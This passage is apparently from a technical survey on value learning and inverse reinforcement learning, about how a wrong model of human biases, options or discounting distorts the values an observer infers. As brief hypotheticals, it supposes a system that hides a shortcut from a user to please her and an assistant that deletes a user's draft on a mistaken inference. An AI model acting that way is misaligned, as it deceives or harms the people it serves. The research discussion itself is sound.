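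In Steinhardt's example, the shop's customers want cold drinks on warm days, but the records leave out the temperature. To compensate, the fitted model may attribute the preference to something else that varied with the weather, or become less certain about everyone's utilities. It may also move the utilities of hot and cold drinks closer together, so that random noise can account for the switching. A customer who drinks iced tea all summer and hot tea all winter would then look nearly indifferent between the two, even though he has a strong preference on any given day. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these effects in practice. He also discusses the design of timber auctions, where more money is at stake and economists need the bidders' real utility functions to predict how they would bid under different rules.

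More data of the same kind does not help. If someone fits a straight line to points that lie on a curve, the slope depends on which stretch of the curve the points come from, and more points from that stretch only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. This is different from overfitting, in which a model fits noise as if it were a pattern because it has too little data.

One commenter thought a sufficiently capable AI system would not get stuck in this way, because it would treat value learning as a research project, consider other kinds of curve, and soon find the one that fits. This works less well for values than for the curve. The points show the curve's bend, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some rival accounts of a person fit every possible observation equally well. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down a well-specified model of a human without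 modeling every neuron.

Steinhardt suggested requiring a model to predict well in a wide range of counterfactual situations (ones that could have arisen but didn't), as well as on the data at hand. The model would then have to get right every feature of the utility function that would affect behavior in any of those situations. He admitted that it was unclear how to train such a model, since nobody observes the counterfactuals. The standard is still useful because one can ask whether a model that met it would have the person's values right.

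### Misjudging options, knowledge and plans

Steinhardt and Evans write that an observer using inverse reinforcement learning can easily be wrong about which actions a person could have taken, what she knew, and what she was planning.

If an observer wrongly believes that someone could have done something, the observer will conclude that she preferred not to do it, as happened with the commuter whose bicycle was at the repair shop. It can also be unclear whether something was an action at all. Suppose somebody attacks an airline pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. A program that labels actions in video will label the blow as an action, and the value learner will treat it as a choice that reveals what the pilot wants. Philosophers and neuroscientists might settle whether it does by studying the pilot's mental processes before the blow. The value learner never observes those processes,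 so it relies on the answer implied by the program's label.

Errors about what a person knows are probably more common. Suppose a man walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes he knew the opening hours will conclude that he didn't go there for a drink and perhaps likes walking. A system that acted on this would plan him a longer walk instead of directing him to an open cafe. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be useless may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a system that learns a person's goals from his laptop keystrokes and infers that he enjoys resetting his passwords, when in fact he keeps forgetting them.

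Long-term plans make values hard to infer from behavior because the record often leaves out the end of the plan. If a student reads course notes online most evenings, a web company may have a log of all her reading, but it is much less likely to have a record of the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result. Snapshots of many different people can't replace a record that follows the same people over time. If a candidate gains two points in the polls after a speech, perhaps 2 percent of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6 percent did while 4 percent went the other way. Likewise, two people doing different things today may want different things, or they may be at different stages of the same plan.

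### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation to see how wrong an observer's inference can be when its model of a person leaves out one bias. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works and loses 1 point, or waits and loses nothing. If she works by the ninth day, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows that working loses her 1 point and has to infer R, which measures how much she cares about the task. Alice waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

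The simulation compares two models of Alice. In the first, she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. The second also allows that she may be a hyperbolic discounter, who divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. This discounting makes people change their minds. A person with k = 1 prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which feels like $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person takes the $100 after all.

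The same reversal produces procrastination. Suppose that k = 1 and that the reward arrives on the tenth day no matter when Alice does the work. Working today feels like losing 1 point, and working tomorrow feels like losing only half a point for the same reward, so she waits. The next morning she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the ninth day she can't wait any longer, and the reward, now one day away, feels like R/2, so she works if R is greater than 2. Even if R = 5, which means she cares a great deal about the paper, she leaves it until the ninth day.

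The first model doesn't allow for such a person. If R outweighs the effort of writing, working today is slightly better than waiting, because delay carries a small penalty. A noisily optimal agent would therefore wait with a probability of at most one half each day, and the chance of six waits in a row is at most 1 in 64. If R is less than the effort, waiting is the right choice and six waits are unsurprising. So after six days of waiting, an observer with the first model is very confident that the paper matters less to Alice than the effort of writing it. An assistant relying on this estimate might take the paper off her calendar. An observer with the second model never becomes confident that she doesn't care, because a discounter who cares also waits.

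Then Alice does the work. A nearly noiseless optimal agent would have done it on the first day or not at all, so the first model now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. Very noisy choices carry little information, so the estimate of R jumps back to an average not much higher than before the first observation. After nine days, the observer has learned almost nothing about whether Alice wanted to meet the deadline. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap between the two models would be wider with more days.

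The second model did better because its designers knew which bias to include. The simulation measures how much worse a model does when it leaves out a known bias, but it doesn't help identify unknown ones.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's last choice exposed the error in the procrastination example, but Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case in which the wrong theory predicts almost everything correctly. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her behavior correctly on 99 days. A system that correctly models the goal, and how each day's work contributes to it, could be right on all 100. But if it has some detail of her plan slightly wrong and mispredicts two of the days, its accuracy falls to 98 percent. A training procedure that selects for accuracy will then choose the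 theory that is completely wrong about her values.

One could object that people's motives show in the details of their behavior. Someone studying for an exam, unlike someone who loves textbooks, skips the chapters that won't be tested. A model that knows about the exam should therefore assign higher probabilities to such details, and a finer measure than plain accuracy would reward it. Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but compare the problem to modeling language. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet in 2017, when Steinhardt and Evans wrote, the models that best predicted the next word ignored the trees and treated text as a simple sequence. The tree structure mattered mostly in rare cases, so getting it right hardly improved the score. Similarly, a deeper theory of a person may hardly improve predictions of what that person does.

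The wrong theory will fail as soon as a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that she will carry on with the boring task. A system built to please her might even hide the shortcut. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that designers could focus on the few predictions most closely tied to the reward function, which in this example means those about day 100. In general, though, a designer would need some idea of the person's goals to know which predictions matter.

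A model that also predicted what she would do about the shortcut would meet Steinhardt's standard of good counterfactual prediction. A month after he proposed it, he and Evans described a case in which a model could meet that standard and still get a person's values wrong. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly in a wide range of counterfactual situations. Most people would still say that he smokes because he is addicted, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They would be relying on what they know about addiction and about what people tend to want from life. Steinhardt and Evans thought this knowledge would be hard to write down as a formal assumption.

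People's decisions tend to agree better with what they really value when they think for a long time, consult experts or try out the options first. A system could give such decisions more weight, or try to predict what people would choose after enough reflection. This approach still relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes, though a more plausible one than random noise. As of 2017, nobody had turned it into a practical and safe algorithm.

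### Writing a known bias into the model

The most direct remedy is to give the observer a better list of human errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its simulated diner walks around a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. She may be a non-discounter, a naive discounter who doesn't foresee her future temptations, or a sophisticated discounter who does. The observer starts with uniform priors over her tastes, her beliefs about which places are open, the type and strength of her discounting, and the noise in her choices, and infers all of them together from her route.

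On one map the diner takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store just before she gets there, and goes in. The observer concludes that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. On another map she takes a long way round to the cafe, as a sophisticated diner would to avoid walking past the donuts. If the noodle shop on that route is closed, the observer also considers that she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. An observer who assumed full knowledge would miss this explanation in the case of the closed cafe.

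One test combined three episodes, and the diner ate donuts in two of them. A standard model infers that she prefers donuts and treats the visit to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the cafe, and this figure rises if high noise is assumed to be less likely at the outset. They showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54 percent, with a margin of error of 7 points, also inferred that she prefers the cafe. This result agrees with the model but is also compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that the model's answer is the natural one.

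Two other experiments dealt with explanations of the diner's choices. In one, 120 people who had seen her choose the cafe twice and knew that she was well informed rated explanations involving temptation highest. In the other, 71 people saw only one of the two routes and explained it in their own words. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, but false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency. All of these experiments used other people's judgments as the standard of correctness. Evans and colleagues assumed that people judge such choices well in simple, familiar settings, and they named finding another standard as a priority for later work.

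An observer can learn more about what people value from an irrational person whose errors are known than from a rational person. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper, gives an example with a hole in the ground. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards near it are, so the observer learns nothing about which reward is larger. An optimist takes the chance and goes for the larger reward, and an observer who knows about the optimism can then tell which one it is.

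An incorrect list of biases can do harm, however. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, a common error known as the planning fallacy. An observer whose list contains only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and an assistant acting on that conclusion could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

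People's errors also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. It covers learners whose average regret shrinks toward zero and learners who become Boltzmann-rational over time. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The observer no longer has to assume that the person is already competent, but still has to assume that she is improving in one of these ways.

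### Learning the bias together with the reward

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They modeled a person as a reward function and a planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann did, and represented the planner by a neural network. When the rewards are known, they can train the network on the person's behavior until it makes the same mistakes as the person. Once the network is trained, they can use the same technique to adjust unknown rewards until the network's output matches what the person did.

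The impossibility theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so the researchers always assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. That still allows for a person who pursues the opposite of every goal, so they combined it with one of two other assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the true rewards for some of the tasks and learns the bias from those before inferring the remaining rewards. In the other, the observer assumes that the person is close to optimal. The researchers first train the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then train it together with the rewards on the person's behavior.

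The demonstrators were also simulated. They moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and their steps sometimes slipped sideways. There were six types: optimal, naive, sophisticated, shortsighted, overconfident and underconfident. The last two misjudged how reliably a step would lead where they intended. Each type had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without, for twelve in total. The observer received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the variant with known rewards it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner collected.

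| Method | Average over all twelve | Optimal, no noise | Optimal with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Learned bias, some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Learned bias, starting from near-optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Learned bias, no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
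| Exact planner in place of the network | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, with a margin of about 7 to 10 points over Boltzmann rationality. It also did better for some of the biased demonstrators. For example, with the noisy version of the sophisticated discounter, the method with known rewards scored 99 percent, compared with 75 percent for the Boltzmann assumption. The method that used neither extra assumption collected almost nothing, as expected from the theorem.

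Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom an exact planner recovered 98 percent of the reward and the learned ones less than 90. The results in the paper's appendix are more mixed. The exact planner also did well with most of the biased demonstrators without noise, recovering 96 percent for the naive discounter, but it did so poorly with several of the noisy ones that its average was lower than those of both learning methods. An exact planner is therefore better when its assumption about noise is roughly right, but otherwise a learned planner is safer, even if it is inaccurate.

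The appendix also contains what may be the clearest experimental illustration of Steinhardt's point, although the paper doesn't present it that way. Shah and colleagues rearranged the walls and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves. For the optimal demonstrator, the method without a starting point predicted best, with 72 percent of moves correct, but the rewards it learned earned only 3 percent of what was possible. The near-optimal start got 64 percent of moves correct. The exact planner predicted worst, with 26 percent correct, yet its rewards earned 98 percent of what was possible. The accuracy figures are an imperfect measure, because several moves are often equally good and a model can be marked wrong for choosing a different one from the demonstrator. Still, anyone who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned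 nothing about the demonstrator's goals.

In a 2020 interview with Filan, Shah said he had expected known rewards to help far more than they did. He also explained that the score mostly depends on whether the inferred rewards identify the best square on the grid, so a reward function can be wrong about much else and still score well. Filan pointed out that the simulated people plan badly from an accurate picture of the world, whereas many human biases are false beliefs about the world. The paper calls it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since they probably use different rules of thumb in different domains. It also leaves tests on real people for later.

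In the interview, Shah suggested that someone who eats cake might be giving in to a short-term impulse at the expense of a long life. Filan replied that the same person puts on a seat belt, so an observer would hardly conclude that the person doesn't care about living. Shah answered that an observer who assumes perfect rationality can explain both behaviors by inferring that people want to avoid dying in violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

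By then Shah no longer accepted the reasoning that had led him to the project, and he was not at all convinced that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI systems. He expected that such a system, if asked to design a city, would read books on city planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. He thought that inferring goals by watching people act would be much less than a fifth of the work.

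### Taking human judgment from language models

Books and conversations are full of judgments about which choices are mistakes. A language model trained on them might already have the knowledge that the other two approaches try to build from psychology or behavior. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 had much of this knowledge.

Barnett addressed the claim to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued for years that human values are too complex to specify easily. MIRI's best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had illustrated the difficulty with a story about a genie. A man wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a building, and the genie moves her without regard for whether she survives, because the wish left out nearly everything the man cared about. Barnett observed that GPT-4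 generally does what its users mean rather than only what they literally write, and that it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Barnett claimed that people can consult GPT-4 to find out how good an outcome is. This goes further than saying that GPT-4 understands human values, which he agreed MIRI had never expected AI systems to be unable to do, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, while GPT-4 answers when asked, with a reliability that Barnett put close to that of an average person. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", which in ambitious value learning would be a learned utility.

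Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting a value into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes this step harder and more dangerous. Barnett answered that he had not claimed otherwise. One commenter tried to restate the issue by saying that human values are complex, so pointing a system at them would take a long message, but that a short one such as "ask GPT what is good" might now be enough. An opponent objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a short message, and nobody thinks it solves part of the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information.

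A language model could plausibly serve as the mistake model for Bob. A model trained on thousands of accounts by smokers who wish they could stop can apply the insight that Steinhardt and Evans found so hard to formalize, and nobody has to write that insight down. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the model learns people's normative assumptions from the text they wrote. That is close to what Armstrong hoped to get from the psychological literature.

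But a designer who relies on such a model still makes an assumption, which is now that what people say about their values is true. Training still rewards only what someone can observe, now the next word in a text or the approval of a human rater. If the raters are systematically wrong, as the distracted ones in Xing's analysis are, the model will learn their errors. Barnett can accept this, because his standard was the judgment of ordinary people and he thought it unreasonable to demand more. Yudkowsky did not want a model of how humans talk about morality to be in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give such a system goals like having a low impact, which he said people don't have in everyday life and so don't write about. A commenter replied that there is plenty of writing about those goals too.

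Barnett based his claim on his experience of using GPT-4, not on a measurement, and offered to bet on a more precise version of it. Easy questions would be a weak test, because the mother should leave the building alive under almost any account of human values. A more informative test would use people like Alice and Bob, whose behavior conflicts with their values, and compare the model's answers with what people conclude after reflection instead of with their first reactions.

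Even a good result would cover only the kinds of situation that people have written about or can judge when asked. Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the discussion, thought that current language models do care about human preferences, but that the important question is whether they still would under far more optimization pressure. Barnett had imagined connecting the value function to a generic maximizer, which would search among outcomes that no one has described. A model fitted to human judgments may be unreliable there, just as Steinhardt's straight line is unreliable on a part of the curve where it had no data.

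## How much modeling error value inference can tolerate

Suppose a woman locks her front door on 99 percent of the mornings when she leaves home. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can work out how much more she values locking the door than leaving it open:

value gap = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is how often she locks it. With β = 1, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6 points. If she locked the door on 99.9 percent of mornings, it would be ln 999, or about 6.9. A change of 0.9 percentage points in her behavior moves the inferred gap by 2.3 points. Between 50 and 50.9 percent, the same change would move it by only 0.04.

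A hundred mornings are too few to tell whether someone locks her door 99 percent or 99.9 percent of the time, because at 99 percent she still has a 37 percent chance of a perfect record. More data would fix that, but not an error in the model. Suppose the observer assumes that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and infers the utility gap between two options from the log odds of her choices. If she actually forgets one thing in a hundred regardless of the stakes, then with enough data every inferred gap will settle near 4.6, and the front door, the gas tap and her child's seat belt will all seem equally important to her. If she drinks tea on 99 percent of mornings and coffee on the rest because she likes a change, having tea will seem as important as the seat belt. The model predicts each of these choices almost perfectly, but a system that relied on it would be indifferent between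 fastening the seat belt and serving her tea instead of coffee.

Whether this example is typical matters a great deal for value learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate mistake model gives mostly accurate values. If a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the values, the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

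### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a mistake model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer assumes the model f, but the person really follows another model g. If her true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R_h that would produce it under f:

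f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if every R_h that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. The observer sees the whole policy, so none of the error comes from too little data.

Skalse and Abate consider two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires R_h and R* to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters because a real system may only find a fairly good policy. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when some combination of three changes turns the first into the second: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, applying shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

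A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors under either standard. Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann model recovers the right best policies whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, for example if she chooses the best action 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. Under the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. If β is actually 2 instead of 1, the gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 points become 2.3 and 3.5, but their ratio stays the same. The maximal causal entropy model, which assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, also tolerates only a wrong weight on the bonus under this standard.

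The result for best policies is of little use to a system that is supposed to outperform people. If the person takes the best action most often in every state, a system can find the best policy without a reward function, by copying her most frequent action in each state. The condition also excludes procrastinators like Alice.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the environment changes, even if the model of the person is exactly right, because of the ambiguity from shaping. A system that acts in situations no human has faced can't avoid such changes.

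### Slightly wrong discount rates and physics

An observer must also assume a discount factor and a transition function, which describes the results of actions. Skalse and Abate found in 2023 that almost any reasonable mistake model loses both guarantees if either assumption is wrong. But both their standards require an exact match. They presumed that nearly right assumptions would give similar rewards, and left checking this to later work.

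A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* replaced the exact match with a distance between reward functions. Ordinary distance between lists of rewards doesn't reliably show how differently two reward functions rank policies. Multiplying all rewards by a thousand moves a reward function far away without changing any choice, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. The paper instead uses a STARC distance, which removes shaping and the movement of reward between outcomes, scales each reward function to length 1, and then takes half the ordinary distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits how much value a system can lose by switching to a policy that the wrong reward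 function prefers.

The paper describes a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two reward functions are almost unrelated. But by the paper's formula, orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error, since it is also the distance between any set of real preferences and complete indifference.

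Skalse and Abate use this distance to identify exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates. The inferred rewards are guaranteed to be within ε of the true ones only if the person behaves just like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward function is within ε of hers, so her biases must have the same effect on her behavior as a slight change in her values.

A wrong discount factor doesn't meet this condition, however small the error. Suppose a person values a point next month at 0.98 points today, while the observer assumes 0.99. Any reward function that explains her behavior can be changed by adding 990 points for moving to a certain town and subtracting 1,000 points for whatever she does there a month later. Under the observer's discount factor, this addition is worth 990 − 0.99 · 1,000 = 0 points, so the new reward function explains her behavior as well as the old one. Under her own,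 it is worth 990 − 980 = 10 points. The observer's data would still fit if the addition were made a thousand times larger or its signs were reversed. The larger addition would be worth 10,000 points to her and could outweigh everything else she cares about. With its signs reversed, she would give up almost anything to avoid the town.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every environment where actions make a difference, for every mistake model that ignores shaping, including all three standard models. If the two discount factors differ at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. Published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right.

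The same holds for the transition function. Suppose a woman is crossing an icy square, and when she steps right she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Under one reward function, each of these moves earns her 1 point. Under another, moving straight right loses her 1 point and each diagonal earns her 2, so the average is also 1. Moves to the left have the opposite values, so she walks right in both cases. An observer who thinks the ground is dry will conclude that moving straight right is good for her. If the second reward function is the true one, a system that acts on this conclusion on dry ground will take her in exactly the wrong direction.

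These results depend on strange reward functions. In the discounting example, the addition must grow as the two discount factors get closer. With an error of 0.01, an addition worth 10 points involves a loss of 1,000, but with an error of 0.0001 it involves a loss of 100,000. Few people gain almost 100,000 points of value from arriving in a town and then lose slightly more than that a month later. An observer who considers such preferences unlikely would rarely infer them. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. For instance, the discount factor stops mattering if only one transition in the environment carries any reward. But it is hard to choose a set that excludes the strange reward functions and still contains the true one.

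Another theorem in the paper concerns small errors in the observed policy. Someone who very slightly prefers cycling to taking the bus might cycle 50.1 percent of the time, while someone who very slightly prefers the bus might cycle 49.9 percent of the time. They have opposite values despite behaving almost identically. No continuous mistake model, including the Boltzmann model, can rule out such reversals. Setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't help, because shaping terms can make a reward function large without affecting any choice. But the theorem no longer applies if the minimum is set for the part that does affect choices. It therefore seems less of a threat to value learning than the results on discounting and transitions, since people's important choices are seldom close to random.

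### When a better model gives better values

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The paper describes the reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model of the person. The paper measures the error in that model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they become more different. If a person locks the door 99 percent of the time and the model predicts 99.9 percent, the divergence is about 0.014.

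Their first theorem shows that, for any record of behavior in a task with continuous actions, one can construct a person who fits the model as closely as one likes but whose reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and low numbers are better if the reward parameter θ is near 0, while high numbers are better if it is near 1. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and the person picked 1 because they vastly overrate a tiny interval around it, so small that their overall behavior hardly differs from the model. The abstract describes such errors as arbitrarily large, though they can't exceed the range of θ.

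Hong and colleagues consider this construction unlikely to occur in practice, because it places the bias exactly on the actions that the observer happened to record. Their main theorem therefore adds two assumptions. One is that a single set of parameters fits the data best under the true model. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Then, on average over records of the person's behavior,

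(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) · (KL divergence between the person and the model).

The divergence is measured only at the true reward parameters and weights each state by how often the person visits it, so the model can be badly wrong about situations that rarely arise. The bound on the squared distance between the parameters is proportional to the divergence, so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the bound on the distance.

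The bound's usefulness depends on c. In the choice about the front door, with θ as the value gap and β = 1, c can't exceed p(1 − p) for any gap the observer considers possible. If gaps of up to 4.6 points are possible, the factor 2/c is at least 200. If gaps of up to 6.9 are possible, it is at least 2,000. When people almost always choose the same way, the bound allows a small error in the model to become a large error in the values, as happened in the opening example.

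Log-concavity is also a doubtful assumption about people. Hong and colleagues explain it by saying that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to prefer vanilla. But some people answer unimportant letters the same day and leave important ones unopened for weeks, because they dread getting the reply wrong, until the matter is so urgent that they have to act. As the stakes rise, the probability of a prompt answer falls and then rises again, which log-concavity rules out. Even good planning can violate it. In the paper's example of a three-by-three grid, moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on the bound when the assumption was false could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

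The assumption of a single best set of parameters is more restrictive. Hong and colleagues make it because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem, but Skalse and Abate's examples depend on that ambiguity. If θ contains only the value of one goal, no reward function in the set can add 990 points in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. This is largely why Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong discount factor rules out any useful guarantee, while Hong and colleagues derive a bound that shrinks steadily as that error shrinks.

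That bound is very loose, however. For errors in the discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A bound of 500 says almost nothing when the whole difference between locking the door 99 and 99.9 percent of the time is 0.014. The optimistic conclusion therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

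The first experiments used three 8-by-4 grids in which a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time, and lava could trap the person. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, which it had to infer from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The simulated people either underestimated how often moves went wrong or were too shortsighted. In both cases, small divergences from the model led to small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergences increased.

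Hong and colleagues then used the computer game Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to use 10,000 recorded observations to infer which of 32 possible positions the pad was in. The simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. The relationship between modeling error and inference error was similar.

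In the test with real people, ten volunteers played a simplified version of the game. Many crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the volunteers and treated it as the true human policy. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with a nearly perfect pilot's. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of the human policy increased, and small errors in the model never caused very large errors in the inferred position.

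This is good evidence that inference can be stable when only one number is unknown, but weaker evidence that research on human biases will steadily improve inferred values. Each model in the series was better because it contained more of the right answer. Real researchers have to improve their models without knowing the right answer, and may still leave out the bias that matters.

### Wrong beliefs about a person's options

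In the experiments with Lunar Lander, the observer knew which moves the player could make. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies an observer who is wrong about a person's options. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that thinks she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

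Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best route they knew across a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava. The robot knew the value of reaching the goal but had to infer how the person felt about lava and about each extra step. In each case, it assumed a list of possible routes that differed from the person's. The researchers ran 24 cases of each kind and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real list, so a negative loss means that the wrong list helped.

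| Best route overall | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| On both lists | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| On both lists | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Only on the robot's list | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Only on the robot's list | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.06 | 6.38 |

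As long as the person could take the best route, errors in the list did little damage on average. Swapping the two lists turns the kind of error in the first row into the kind in the second. The person picks the same route from either list, so whatever the robot loses in one case it gains in the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero whenever the person would choose the same option from both lists and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse, though an individual robot can still do badly.

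The largest losses occurred when the robot assumed the person had a better route than she really did and also overlooked some of her real options. Suppose she knows only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that she likes lava and long journeys, when in fact she dislikes both. Including her other bad route in the list would have given the robot some evidence that she was trying to avoid lava.

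The average loss of 2.06 comes from a few extreme cases, including one of 24.7. The median loss was zero for every kind of error. With only 24 cases, the average is too uncertain to show how common such reversals are, but the example shows that they happen.

The lists in these cases were random, so Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot thought she had also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This one difference made the robot lose 0.67 points and infer her preferences very inaccurately.

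Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should give the robot a long list of options, because leaving out real ones makes the worst reversals possible. A long list reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In the supermarket, the robot's list contains everything the shopper noticed. She noticed only one packet, so she again chose the worst option on the list, and the robot infers the reverse of her preferences.

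### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate's theorems are about what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward function. A single counterexample rules out such a guarantee, so the theorems don't show that large errors are common. Hong and colleagues' main theorem averages over the records a person might produce, and their experiments test biases that people plausibly have. These results are closer to what a designer would see in practice, but only for tasks where the form of the reward function is already known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites similar evidence from *Human irrationality*, whose experiments found that a wrong model of a person's mistakes can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

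The appendix to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes how to turn a worst-case result into a typical-case one. Suppose a designer can name a set of reward functions that contains the true one with 95 percent probability, and the observer chooses only from this set. If the mistake model is robust within the set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with at least 95 percent probability. A designer can easily write down such a set for the position of a landing pad, but choosing one for everything a person cares about requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behavior.

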